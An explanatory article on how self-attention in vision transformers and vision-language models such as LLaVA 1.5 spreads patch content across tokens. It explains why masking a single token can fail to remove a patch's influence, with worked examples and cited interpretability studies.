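# How self-attention spreads information across image patch tokens, and why masking one token can miss it

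## What is a patch token, and what does it mean to mask one?

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector called a patch token, and runs the tokens through a stack of layers that mix information between them. Many AI systems that answer questions about pictures contain one. Researchers who want to know which part of a picture such a system relies on often mask a token by removing its content, then check whether the answer changes. "Masking" can refer to several operations, which act at different points between the pixels and the answer and don't all remove the same thing.

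Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced this design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, which applied the transformer, an architecture built for text, to images with as few changes as possible. Cutting an image of H by W pixels into squares of P by P pixels gives N = HW/P² patches. The network flattens each patch into a list of colour values and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length. It then adds a position embedding, a learned vector specific to the patch's place in the image, because the colour values alone do not record where the patch was. At the start of training these embeddings hold no information about rows and columns, so the network has to learn from data which patches are neighbours.

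### From pixels to an answer in LLaVA 1.5

A vision-language model joins a vision transformer to a language model so it can take an image and a question and produce text. LLaVA 1.5 is a convenient example because it is simple and open, and interpretability papers from 2026 still use it, although current systems far outperform it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it from a vision encoder called CLIP, a small connecting network called the projector, and a language model called Vicuna.

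The vision encoder turns patches into tokens. It comes from CLIP, where it was trained alongside a text network so that an image and a matching caption end up with similar vectors. LLaVA 1.5 first crops the picture to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. Each patch is 14 pixels a side, so the picture divides into 24 rows and 24 columns, or 576 patches. Each patch contains 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values.

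The 576 tokens have the same layout, called the token grid. Counting from zero, the token at row 14, column 12 corresponds to pixels 196 to 209 down and 168 to 181 across. The network stores the tokens as one sequence, row after row, so this token is at position 24 × 14 + 12 = 348. Its neighbour to the right is at 349, and its neighbour below is 24 places later, at 372.

The tokens then pass through the encoder's layers. Each layer has a self-attention step, which lets every token take in content from every other, and a step that processes each token separately. The output is still 576 vectors in the same order, which *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a book on vision-language models, describes as "contextualized patch features". These features can be taken from before or after the encoder's last layer, and *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper on the original LLaVA, considers both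 options.

The projector, a two-layer network, then converts each token into a vector of the size the language model expects. It processes each token separately, so it doesn't mix information between them. In the last step, described in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024), the language model reads the 576 converted tokens, followed by the tokens of the user's question, and generates its answer. In the encoder, each patch token can draw on every other patch token. Attention in the language model is causal, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Patch tokens therefore continue to mix after the encoder, but only in reading order, so a token in row 14 can take in content from row 3 but not from row 20.

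Other models use different layouts. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) reports that LLaVA-NeXT, a successor, can split one image into up to five groups of 576 tokens (2,880 in total) and encode each group independently. Two tokens from different groups may then cover adjacent pixels but never exchange information inside the encoder.

The encoder also has one token that doesn't correspond to any patch. Dosovitskiy and colleagues put a learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence to gather information from the whole image. A classifier then uses only this token to classify the image. Li, Koh and Du (2024) point out in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* that CLIP also compares images with captions using only the class token, whereas LLaVA 1.5 passes the patch tokens to its language model.

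For the reverse test, they trained a version of LLaVA 1.5 whose language model received only the class token. One of their tests gives the model two photographs and two captions that differ in the word "left" or "right", and counts the pair as solved only if the model matches both correctly. The class-token version solved 8.7% of pairs and the ordinary version solved 68.9%, while guessing would solve 25%. Spatial detail evidently reaches the language model through the patch tokens, but this doesn't show that each token holds the detail of its own patch and nothing else.

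### A patch is not its token

A patch is a fixed region of pixels, but its token changes as it passes through the encoder. At the input, the patch's 588 colour values and position completely determine the token's vector. The first self-attention step adds content from elsewhere in the image, so the vector then depends on other patches too. After twenty-odd such steps, the token is a summary that may cover its own patch, the object around it and some of the scene.

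Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, measured how much an object's surroundings affect its tokens. They replaced everything outside a marked object in each photograph with grey, then compared the object's tokens in the two versions. They used only patches wholly inside the object, so the pixels in those patches were identical. If each token had depended only on its own patch, the cosine similarity between the two versions (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) would have been 1. It averaged 0.57 in LLaVA 1.5 and 0.68 in InternVL3.5, a newer model.

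These figures are averages over all the layers the study examined, so they do not isolate the vision encoder. Grey is also an input, and some of the change may come from tokens taking in information from a large blank area rather than losing information about a kitchen or a beach. Still, the tokens changed a lot even though their pixels stayed the same.

Masking a region at the encoder's input therefore tests whether the model needs its pixels, while masking a token at the encoder's output tests whether the language model needs that token's vector, whatever information it now holds. An experiment in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) shows how much the results can differ. It takes a vision transformer trained to classify photographs and ranks the patches by a score that is high when a patch's features correlate strongly with the class token. Most of the high-scoring patches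 were background. Masking up to 70% of the patches in the input image, highest scores first, did not hurt accuracy and sometimes improved it, while masking the lowest-scoring patches first cut accuracy by as much as 60%.

Background tokens therefore hold much of the information about the class, even though the background pixels hardly matter. The paper attributes this to content from the foreground spreading into background tokens. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) identifies one way such mixing happens, in which patch tokens attend to the class token and pick up global information from it.

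### What each kind of mask removes

The oldest method is to replace pixels. The researcher covers a region with black, an average colour, random noise or a blur, then runs the whole model on the altered picture. Because the replacement comes before every other step, no later stage has access to the patch's original content, except for what a blur preserves. The encoder still produces a token for the altered patch, such as a token for a black square.

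Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that this can spoil the experiment. When they blacked out patches at random, a ResNet-50, an older, convolutional type of network, drifted towards answers such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle" because it was classifying the pattern of the mask.

Jain and colleagues' remedy was to drop the token, which is possible because a transformer can take any number of tokens, whereas a convolutional network needs a complete rectangle of pixels. They cut the image into patches, added the position embeddings, and deleted the unwanted tokens before the first self-attention layer. The remaining tokens kept their positions, and the encoder received nothing from the deleted patches. Even with large parts of the image gone, their small vision transformer kept its original answer or gave a sensible one. Blacking out pixels harmed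 the transformer less than it harmed the ResNet, but dropping tokens worked better still. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) relies on the same property and shows more examples of masked images that a transformer handles but a ResNet-50 does not.

When a token is removed matters as much as removing it. The method in *Don't Ask the LLM* also discards patch tokens, keeping as few as 64 of LLaVA's 576 to save computation, but only after the encoder has mixed information between them. Removing a token at that stage also shifts every later one by a place in the language model's sequence, unless the experimenter preserves the original numbering.

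Mean ablation keeps a token's position but replaces its vector with an average. Neo and colleagues apply it to LLaVA just after the projector. They replace the vectors at a chosen set of positions with the mean of the tokens from 50,000 ImageNet photographs and leave the other positions unchanged. The encoder has already processed the unaltered image by then, so the ablation removes only the projected encoder output at the chosen positions.

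They prefer an average to a vector of zeros because LLaVA's image tokens are much longer vectors than its text tokens, so a vector of zeros would be unlike any input the language model was trained on. The average only approximately matches the image tokens' length, since the average of many vectors is usually shorter than their average length and never longer.

Replacing a token with an average over a dataset, called mean ablation, also preserves some information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that it deletes the information that varies across the chosen dataset and keeps whatever is constant. A mean over varied photographs therefore removes the information about the dog, while a mean over dog photographs would keep much of it. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that papers often leave such choices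 and the choice of metric implicit, although the result can depend on them.

Attention masking cuts connections between tokens without removing any token's content. Before a self-attention layer mixes tokens, it computes a score for every pair, which governs how much one token takes from the other. The researcher sets chosen scores to minus infinity, which makes the corresponding weights exactly zero, and the remaining weights rescale to sum to one. This can be done in any layer of the encoder or the language model, and it can stop one token or all tokens from attending to the target token, the one whose contribution the experiment is testing. If only the last position of the prompt loses access to the target token, every other token can still draw on it.

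Masking attention to a token in every layer has the same effect on the other tokens as dropping it. Jain and colleagues use this in their code. When images in a batch have lost different numbers of tokens, they pad the shorter sequences with dummy tokens and mask attention to the dummies.

In activation patching, the replacement vector comes from a second image. Suppose a researcher asks a model the same question about a photo of a dog and a photo of a cat. She runs the model on the cat photo and saves the vectors, then runs it on the dog photo and, at some layer, swaps in the cat photo's vectors at one or more positions. The swap removes only the information that differs between the two images at those positions, so any information the vectors share, such as information about fur or a sofa, remains.

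Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of the swap determines what it tests. Putting corrupted content into a clean run tests whether the original content was necessary for the answer, while putting clean content into a corrupted run tests whether that content is sufficient to restore the answer.

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, score such swaps on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model assigns "cat" a probability of 0.02 for the dog picture, 0.98 for the cat picture and 0.50 in the patched run, the score is (0.50 − 0.02) / (0.98 − 0.02), or one half. They prefer patching to attention masking for most of their analysis, because a small drop after blocking a connection could mean either that the connection was unimportant or that the model compensated by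 another path, as models did in their experiments. Attention masking can show what a model is able to do without a connection, which may differ from what it normally does.

### One token on a dog's face

For example, a photograph might show a dog whose face covers about five rows and five columns of the token grid, with the nose inside the single patch at row 14, column 12. A researcher runs the picture through LLaVA's encoder and projector, mean-ablates the token at that position, and asks the model what animal the picture shows. The model still outputs "dog".

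If a model still recognises a dog after the token for its nose is masked, the nose may still have contributed. The ears and eyes lie under other tokens, and most people would recognise the animal without its nose, so a better test is a question that only the nose patch can settle. Suppose the dog has a pink nose, which is unusual enough that a guess would probably be wrong, and a researcher asks for its colour. She masks the token after the encoder has run, and the model still answers "pink". It has given the right answer without the vector at the position of the only patch that showed the colour. If she had painted the patch grey before the encoder ran, the encoder would have received no pink pixels.

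## How does self-attention carry one patch's content into other tokens?

If the model was not guessing when it answered "pink", information about the nose had reached other tokens before the researcher masked the token at row 14, column 12. Only self-attention could have carried it there, because every other step in the encoder processes each token separately. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, but one head is enough to show how the copying works.

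### One head in one layer

Let x₁ to xₙ be the tokens that enter a layer, each a list of d numbers. In LLaVA 1.5's encoder, n is 577 (the 576 patch tokens and the class token) and d is 1,024. The head multiplies every token by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get three shorter vectors:

- a query, qᵢ = xᵢW_Q, which helps determine which tokens token i draws on;
- a key, kⱼ = xⱼW_K, which helps determine which tokens draw on token j;
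- a value, vⱼ = xⱼW_V, which is the content other tokens can take from token j.

The head compares token i's query with token j's key to get a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₕ

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

Here dₕ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, which is 64 in this encoder. Token i's weights are positive and sum to one. With only three tokens, scores of 2, 1 and 0 would give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

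The head then adds up the values in proportion to these weights. A fourth learned matrix, the output projection W_O, converts the sum back to a vector of length d, and the layer adds this to the token's old state:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼW_O

The addition of the old state is known as the residual connection. With several heads, the layer adds one such sum for each head. (The formulas leave out constant terms and a normalisation step that rescales each token before the head reads it.)

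*Token Transformation Matters* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) points out that vⱼW_O equals xⱼ multiplied by the single matrix W_VW_O. A token's new state is therefore its old state plus a weighted sum of transformed tokens, usually including the token itself. Because the value has only 64 numbers, one head can pass on only part of what a 1,024-number token contains. For example, it could copy the nose's colour but not its texture.

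Suppose the token to the right of the nose, which covers part of the dog's cheek, gives the nose token a weight of 0.3. Self-attention then adds 0.3 times the transformed nose vector to the cheek token without removing anything from the nose token. The weights each token gives must sum to one, but the total weight a token receives can be greater than one. If all 577 tokens gave the nose token a weight of 0.1, each would gain 0.1 times the transformed nose vector.

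Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that information a layer adds to a token stays there unless a later layer deletes it. They also believe that language models often set aside part of a token's vector for information about other tokens.

### Paths through several layers

After attention, a small network called an MLP transforms each token separately. The next layer's attention then uses the updated tokens, so information the cheek token received from the nose can spread to other tokens.

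The algebra is simplest with one head per layer, no MLPs and fixed attention weights. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the tokens, A₁ and A₂ the attention weights in the two layers, and M₁ and M₂ the corresponding products W_VW_O. The result after two layers is:

X₂ = X + A₁XM₁ + A₂XM₂ + A₂A₁XM₁M₂

The first term is the original content, which the residual connections preserve. The next two are content that moved in only one of the layers. The last is content that moved in both, and its weights are

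(A₂A₁)ᵢⱼ = Σₖ (A₂)ᵢₖ(A₁)ₖⱼ

To find how much of token j reaches token i, one multiplies the weights along each path between them and adds up the results. Across two layers, this sum includes every token k that could be the intermediate stop. With 24 layers and 577 tokens, there are about 10⁶³ paths between any two tokens, counting those that stay in place for some layers, and most contribute almost nothing.

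Indirect copying may matter little in some models. Elhage and colleagues, who worked out this expansion into paths, measured the effect of its terms in a small language model with two attention layers and no MLPs. Content that two heads moved in succession had little effect on the model's predictions, although the researchers suspected it would matter more in larger models.

A different interaction mattered more in that model. A first-layer head changed the keys that second-layer heads used, and so changed where those heads read from. The expansion above doesn't show this effect because it holds the attention weights fixed. In an image, the nose token might help make a neighbouring token more recognisable as part of a dog, and tokens on the ears might then give that neighbour more weight. The nose would have influenced the ears even if none of its own content had reached them.

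### A toy example

In a simple example of how quickly content can spread, one token far from the edge of the image starts with a signal of 1 and all the others start with 0. Each layer replaces every token's signal with a weighted average along its row, taking 1/2 from the token itself and 1/4 from the neighbour on either side, and then does the same along the columns. In each layer, a token therefore keeps 1/4 of its own signal and takes 1/8 from each of its four side neighbours and 1/16 from each of its four diagonal neighbours.

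After two layers the signal covers a square of 25 tokens. The numbers below are in 256ths of the original signal.

| | 2 left | 1 left | Same column | 1 right | 2 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 up | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 up | 4 | 16 | 24 | 16 | 4 |
| Same row | 6 | 24 | **36** | 24 | 6 |
| 1 down | 4 | 16 | 24 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 down | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The starting token now holds 36/256 of its signal, or 14%. Each side neighbour holds 24/256 and each diagonal neighbour 16/256. Two more layers would reduce the starting token's share to about 7.5%.

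The 36 is the sum of three kinds of path. Signal that stayed in the starting token through both layers contributes 16/256 (1/4 × 1/4). Signal that moved to a side neighbour and came back contributes another 16/256 (four paths of 1/8 × 1/8), and signal that moved to a diagonal neighbour and came back contributes the last 4/256. More than half of the signal in the starting token has therefore been in another token.

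In a real model, attention weights depend on content, so the nose token might draw heavily on an ear token ten columns away and hardly at all on the wall beside the dog's head. Information need not spread evenly in all directions or stay local, and how far it spreads in practice has to be measured. Each layer also has many heads (16 in LLaVA 1.5's encoder), which can draw on different tokens and copy different features.

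The toy example also treats the signal as a single quantity split among the tokens. In a real encoder, value matrices transform the content as they copy it, and two copies can reinforce each other or cancel out. An MLP can then amplify a faint copy or erase a strong one. A neighbour with 24/256 of the signal might therefore hold everything the model needs to answer "pink", or nothing it can use.

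### Why a large weight need not mean a large influence

Attention weights are easy to extract and plot, and it is tempting to read them as a map of influence. But a weight only multiplies a vector, and what the vector adds depends on its length and direction too. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine all three. Let ṽⱼ be the transformed value vⱼW_O and oᵢ the head's total output for token i. Token j's contribution is then:

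cᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ × (‖ṽⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(oᵢ, ṽⱼ)

The second factor is the length of the transformed value relative to that of the output. The third is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The contributions sum to one, but some can be negative.

For example, suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, and their transformed values are at right angles, with lengths of 0.1 and 5. The weighted vectors then have lengths of 0.09 and 0.5. The first token gets 90% of the attention but contributes only about 3% of the output's squared length.

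Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested this measure on four language models by removing the values of the tokens it ranked highest or lowest and checking how much worse the models predicted text. The measure identified important tokens better than the alternatives they tried, and raw attention weights did worst.

Vision-language models can have an extreme version of this mismatch. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied "sinks", image tokens that receive at least 100 times the average attention whatever the question, even though they lie outside the object the question is about. In four models, the sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention paid to the image in the layer where they were strongest, but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output. When the researchers edited the sinks' keys to stop the sinks from attracting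 attention, accuracy changed by at most three percentage points.

The Gemma-4 models were an exception. In most of their layers, a token can attend only to a limited window of positions, and there the image sinks carried values of ordinary size. Removing them changed the models' output noticeably. A heavily attended token can therefore be almost irrelevant in one model and important in another, so attention weights alone do not show how much a token matters.

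### What rollout and gradients measure

Weights in a single layer have another limitation, which is that they connect tokens that have already mixed. If the class token gives a weight of 0.2 to the token at row 14, column 12 in the last layer, it is reading a summary of many patches. Attention rollout tries to trace such weights back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced it for text models. They average each layer's attention weights over the heads and mix in the identity matrix I to stand for the residual connection:

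Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

Rollout then multiplies these matrices across the layers, which adds up all the paths as in the toy example. It assumes the equal split, so every token keeps at least half of its content in each layer. Rollout can't reproduce the toy example, where a token can keep only a quarter.

Abnar and Zuidema checked rollout on a small six-layer model that predicts whether a sentence's next verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, measured the effect on the prediction, and compared the resulting ranking of words with the rankings from raw attention and rollout. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. The advantage nearly vanished in DistilBERT, a larger model they tested on sentiment classification. There, the correlation with gradient-based rankings was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

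Rollout also works on vision transformers, but *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that its map does not depend on which class the model predicts. For a photograph of a dog on a sofa, rollout produces the same map whether the class to explain is "dog" or "sofa".

A more serious problem for anyone measuring spread is that rollout ignores the value and output matrices, normalisation and MLPs, as Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) stress in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*. Multiplying many averaging matrices can also make all the tokens appear to draw on the same mixture of sources. Biccari and colleagues saw this tendency grow with depth in models that predict age from metabolic measurements, and they caution that the pattern alone is not evidence that a model has learned anything. If a rollout map shows thorough mixing in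 a deep encoder, much of that mixing may come from the multiplication.

A gradient measures how much an output, such as the score for "pink", would change per unit of a very small change in an input, such as the nose patch. It covers the whole computation, including the MLPs, the value matrices, and the patch's effect on where other tokens attend. Attention weights still matter because they scale the gradients passed backwards as well as the values passed forwards. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) shows that the gradient reaching a token's value is the sum of the gradients at every token that attends to it, each multiplied by the corresponding attention weight.

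Gradients describe only the effects of small changes. If the model already gives "pink" a probability near 1 for the nose color, a slight change to the patch may barely affect that probability, even if removing the patch would change the answer. Gradients, path weights and the effect of removal can therefore disagree in a trained model, although they agree in the toy example because its weights are fixed and every step is linear.

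The alternative is to remove patches and measure the effect. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) did this in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* by masking attention to the chosen patches in every layer. They trained a second network to estimate each patch's average effect across many combinations of other patches. Its estimates identified influential patches more accurately overall than rollout or the gradient methods they compared. Their removal starts at the encoder's input, so it does not show what happens when a token is masked after its content has spread.

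### Which way content can flow

In the encoder, opposite corners of the image can exchange information within a single layer. LLaVA's causal language model uses the same attention formula but sets the score sᵢⱼ to minus infinity whenever token j comes after token i. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) writes out this causal mask for a sequence of image tokens followed by text. The nose token can therefore pass content to its neighbours on the right and below, but not to those on the left or above. In total, 227 of the other 575 patch tokens can attend to it. The tokens to the left and above may still hold content from the nose, because the encoder could have passed it to them earlier.

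Row order also distorts distance: the patch below a given patch is as close in the image as the patch to its right, but 24 times as far away in the sequence. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MCA-LLaVA* that the language model's position encoding uses distance in the sequence and tends to reduce attention as that distance grows. In LLaVA 1.5, they found that the question's tokens drew most on the lower right of the image, which comes last in the sequence.

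Patch tokens can still benefit from further mixing in the language model after an image encoder has already mixed them. Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, trained LLaVA-style models in which attention inside the language model could no longer update the image tokens, though text tokens could still attend to them. The average score on two vision-focused benchmarks fell from 39.3 to 24.9 with a 3-billion-parameter language model and from 45.0 to 40.8 with a 7-billion-parameter one, so the larger model depended less on this extra mixing.

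In *From Drop-off to Recovery*, Wu, Kim and Akata (2026) studied what the extra mixing does. They trained simple classifiers to predict the type of object or surface from each patch token at each layer, and chose images where the model confused two types, such as a ceiling with the sky. When they stopped image tokens from attending to those already correctly classified as ceiling, more of the mistakes persisted into later layers. When they instead blocked attention to the tokens wrongly classified as sky, the mistakes cleared up faster. Patch tokens therefore seem to pass on both correct and incorrect information about what they show.

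In a version trained with image tokens attending to each other in both directions, the first patch token's accuracy rose by 14.35 percentage points. Without this change, that token cannot attend to any other patch inside the language model. The gain was smaller for later tokens, and the best overall segmentation score with the CLIP encoder rose by only 0.42 points, so attending to some of the other patches seems to work nearly as well as attending to all of them.

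Some released models already let image tokens attend to each other in both directions. Google's Gemma 3 does this while keeping the rest of the sequence causal. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3's encoder divides an image into 4,096 patches and then pools them into 256 tokens. Each token that reaches the language model therefore covers 16 patches, so masking one token masks a larger area than a single patch.

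An image token in Gemma 3 still cannot attend to a question that comes after the image, so its content is the same whatever the user asks. A related model, T5Gemma 2, removes this restriction too. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how T5Gemma 2 processes the image tokens and the prompt together in a second encoder with bidirectional attention. A question about the dog's nose can then change what the patch tokens contain, and the same patch's content may spread differently when the question is about the sofa.

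## How far does information spread in trained models?

In the toy example, a signal could move only one token further in each layer. In trained models, researchers measure the spread of information in three ways. Attention distance is the average distance between a token and the tokens a head draws on to update it. Causal influence is how much altering a patch or token changes the model's answer or another token. Decodable content is what a simple classifier, called a probe, can predict from a token's vector.

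These measures can disagree. A token can receive a large attention weight but have little influence, as with the sinks, and a probe might find the nose's colour in a token on the sofa even though the model never uses that copy.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) showed how much a token's influence on the output can differ from what can be decoded from it. They fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes, each filling exactly one or three patches. They ran the model on a picture with two shapes, A and B, and on a copy with B removed, then replaced A's token in the second run with the one from the first. A looks the same in both pictures, so the swap would have changed nothing if the token had described only its own patch. In the middle layers, the swap changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, so A's token had evidently picked up information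 about the rest of the picture.

A probe could barely decode the count from these middle-layer tokens. In the last layers, it could decode the count from a shape's token with more than 90% accuracy, but by then swapping the token no longer affected the answer. This is partly because the classifier uses only the class token, so any information in the patch tokens at the end goes unused. In LLaVA 1.5, information that reaches the patch tokens late could still matter.

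### Mean attention distance

Mean attention distance, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues proposed, multiplies each attention weight by the distance it spans and averages the result over all tokens. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, define it for one head as:

δᵢⱼ = ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ / (√2 (G − 1))

D = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ δᵢⱼ

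Here pᵢ is the row and column of token i, G is the number of rows in a square token grid, and N = G² is the number of patch tokens. They leave out the class token and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. Dividing by the grid's diagonal keeps D between 0 and 1, and D is 0 if every token attends only to itself. On their 8 × 8 grid, a head that attended only to adjacent tokens would score 0.10, and one that attended evenly to the whole grid would score 0.42.

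Because the measure is an average, it can hide long-range attention. A token that gives 90% of its weight to itself and 10% to a token ten columns away has the same mean distance as one that gives all its weight to a token one column away.

Santiago Toledo and Martínez used the measure to test whether training methods affect how local attention becomes. They trained small vision transformers, with eight layers of eight heads, on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. With only random cropping and flipping, the most local of the 64 heads had a distance of 0.316. When they added three common training techniques, that distance was 0.008. The nearest other token is 0.10 away, so a head with that average must give at least about 92% of its weight to the token itself and copies almost nothing, even from neighboring tokens.

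They then tried all eight combinations of the three techniques and found that only CutMix mattered. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and has the model predict both labels in proportion to their areas. Every combination with CutMix produced a head at 0.024 or below, while no combination without it went below 0.210. They attribute this to CutMix forcing the model to recognise things from part of a picture, which favours evidence from nearby patches. Another technique, AutoAugment, raised accuracy as much as CutMix but produced no such head, so two models with equal accuracy can mix their tokens differently.

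The effect was much smaller on two other datasets, where the lowest distance fell from 0.317 to 0.199 and from 0.301 to 0.244. The researchers ran each condition once, on a model with 2.4 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. These figures describe only the most local head. In the same CIFAR-100 model, the head with the longest reach had a distance of 0.482, more than uniform attention would give.

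In the models with CutMix, attention was local in the early layers and widened in deeper ones. Santiago Toledo and Martínez note that Raghu and colleagues had earlier found local heads in the early layers of models pretrained on about 300 million images. Large models trained on only 1.2 million images did not develop them, although a smaller model did to some degree.

How far attention reaches also depends on how a model is trained. A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by reconstructing images from which most of the patches, typically 75%, are missing. Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, measured attention distances of roughly 80 to 120 pixels in every head and layer of an MAE, on images 224 pixels wide with no patches removed. Attention spread evenly over the whole grid would give about 117 pixels. They suspect that a model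 with so few visible patches in training cannot rely on neighbouring patches, so it learns to attend to distant ones from the first layer onward.

Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond [cls]*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that patches exchange less information in an MAE than in joint-embedding models, which learn to give similar vectors to different views of the same image. In the later layers, the MAE's patch tokens gave more of their attention weight to themselves. Their attention also had lower entropy, which means that the weight was concentrated on fewer tokens.

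Both results can be true, since a token might draw on only a few others that are all far away. They are still somewhat hard to reconcile, because the weight a token gives itself counts as zero distance and lowers the average distance. Neither measurement includes the value vectors, so neither shows how much content the attention moved.

A layer's depth doesn't reliably predict how far its attention spreads, either. *Growing to See* (2026) examines MAE and DINOv3 models that grow deeper during training, including some that grow by stacking layers. In the stacked MAE, each group of four layers starts with broad attention, becomes most local in its third layer, and widens again in the fourth. It would therefore be wrong to assume that tokens in this model's early layers hold only local content.

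### What happens when one patch changes

A more direct test is to change a single patch and track the other tokens. In *Leveraging Vision Transformers to Propose a Context-Dependent Computational Mechanism*, Saha, Konkle and Alvarez (2025) did this with faces. They used a vision transformer trained to recognise people, with patches of 32 × 32 pixels. In photographs of nine people, they widened each person's nose in five steps, keeping every change inside one patch.

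For comparison, they added random noise to the nose or scrambled its pixels. They calibrated these changes so that, before any self-attention, the patch's vector moved as far as it did for the wider nose. Any later difference between the conditions would then come from the kind of change, not its size.

The tokens outside the nose changed, although their pixels had not. By the third step of widening the nose, the model identified nearly all the images as someone else. The researchers plotted the model's confidence in the right person across the five steps and measured the area under the curve, where a smaller area means a greater loss of confidence. The area was 1.60 for the wider nose, 3.44 for noise and 3.39 for scrambled pixels.

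They then ran the altered images again, but at every layer they gave the class token the nose token from the original photograph. The area rose only from 1.60 to 1.81, whereas the swap should have restored the person's identity if the damage had been mainly in the nose token. Nearly all the effect of the new nose was therefore reaching the class token through other patches.

This is similar to masking the token for the dog's nose, and it suggests that looking only at a patch's own token can miss the patch's influence. The study is small and covers one specialised model, and faces may make this result more likely because recognising someone depends on how the features fit together. It also compares the nose with the rest of the face as a whole, so it doesn't show how the influence falls off with distance.

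*Probing Information Flow in Vision Transformers through Controlled Attention Perturbation* (2026) compares near and far connections by cutting attention links between tokens without changing the image. One of its patterns keeps links between nearby tokens and adds some long-range shortcuts. When the researchers tested these two kinds of link separately, models with only local links outperformed models with only random links by a factor of 7.6. They concluded that the local links, not the shortcuts, preserved performance.

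The amount of mixing a model needed depended heavily on the task. Cutting 75% of the links reduced performance by 2% for retrieval with CLIP and by 7% for classification. Image generation with a diffusion model degraded by 274%, perhaps because errors build up over its 250 steps.

These results show which links matter most to performance, but not where a patch's content goes. Even if a model loses little when its distant links are cut, distant tokens may have held redundant copies of that content. When someone tests a patch by masking its token, a redundant copy may be enough to restore the answer.

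### Content far from its own patch

A study of image retrieval shows that some information travels a long way. In *Beyond Resolution*, Meivar, Kedem and colleagues (2026) rendered 3,021 3D objects on a plain grey background at five camera distances. Given one picture of an object, the system had to find a picture of the same object from another distance. The score was recall at rank 1, the share of searches in which the top result is correct.

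| Tokens used to describe each image | Recall at rank 1 |
|---|---|
| Class token | 0.845 |
| Patch tokens inside the object's bounding box | 0.793 |
| All patch tokens, averaged | 0.617 |
| Background patch tokens only | 0.583 |
| Background only, without those within two patches of the object | 0.620 |

The background patches were plain grey, and random guessing would almost never find the right object. Meivar and colleagues removed the tokens closest to the object in case slivers of its outline explained the result, and the score went up. The information must have reached the background through attention, and it was still present more than a couple of patches from the object's edge.

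The information is also fairly specific. The collection has about 25 objects per category, so knowing that the object was a backpack, for example, would not be enough to identify it. However, the score comes from many background tokens together, so it doesn't show that any one of them could identify the object. A blank grey surround may also give a model more spare room for information from distant patches than a normal photograph does.

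A few patch tokens do hold a lot of information from distant parts of the image. Darcet and colleagues first described these tokens, which often lie in plain sky or wall, have unusually long vectors, and hold information about the whole image instead of their own patch. They are called register-like tokens, after the registers where a processor keeps temporary data.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) trained a probe to name the class of an ImageNet photograph from one token of DINOv2-L, a large self-supervised vision transformer. The probe was right 85.6% of the time with the class token, 84.5% with a register-like token, and 73.3% with an ordinary token from the centre of the image. The last figure is high for a single patch, but the centre of an ImageNet photograph often lies on the object, so some of the evidence may come from the patch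 itself.

Researchers traced the long vectors in one CLIP-type model to fewer than ten neurons in the MLP of a single layer. By switching on a small set of such neurons at other positions, they could move the register-like tokens anywhere in the image, or into an extra token outside it. Switching the neurons off cut accuracy by about 20%, so the model needs these tokens, but their position matters little and doesn't indicate where their content came from.

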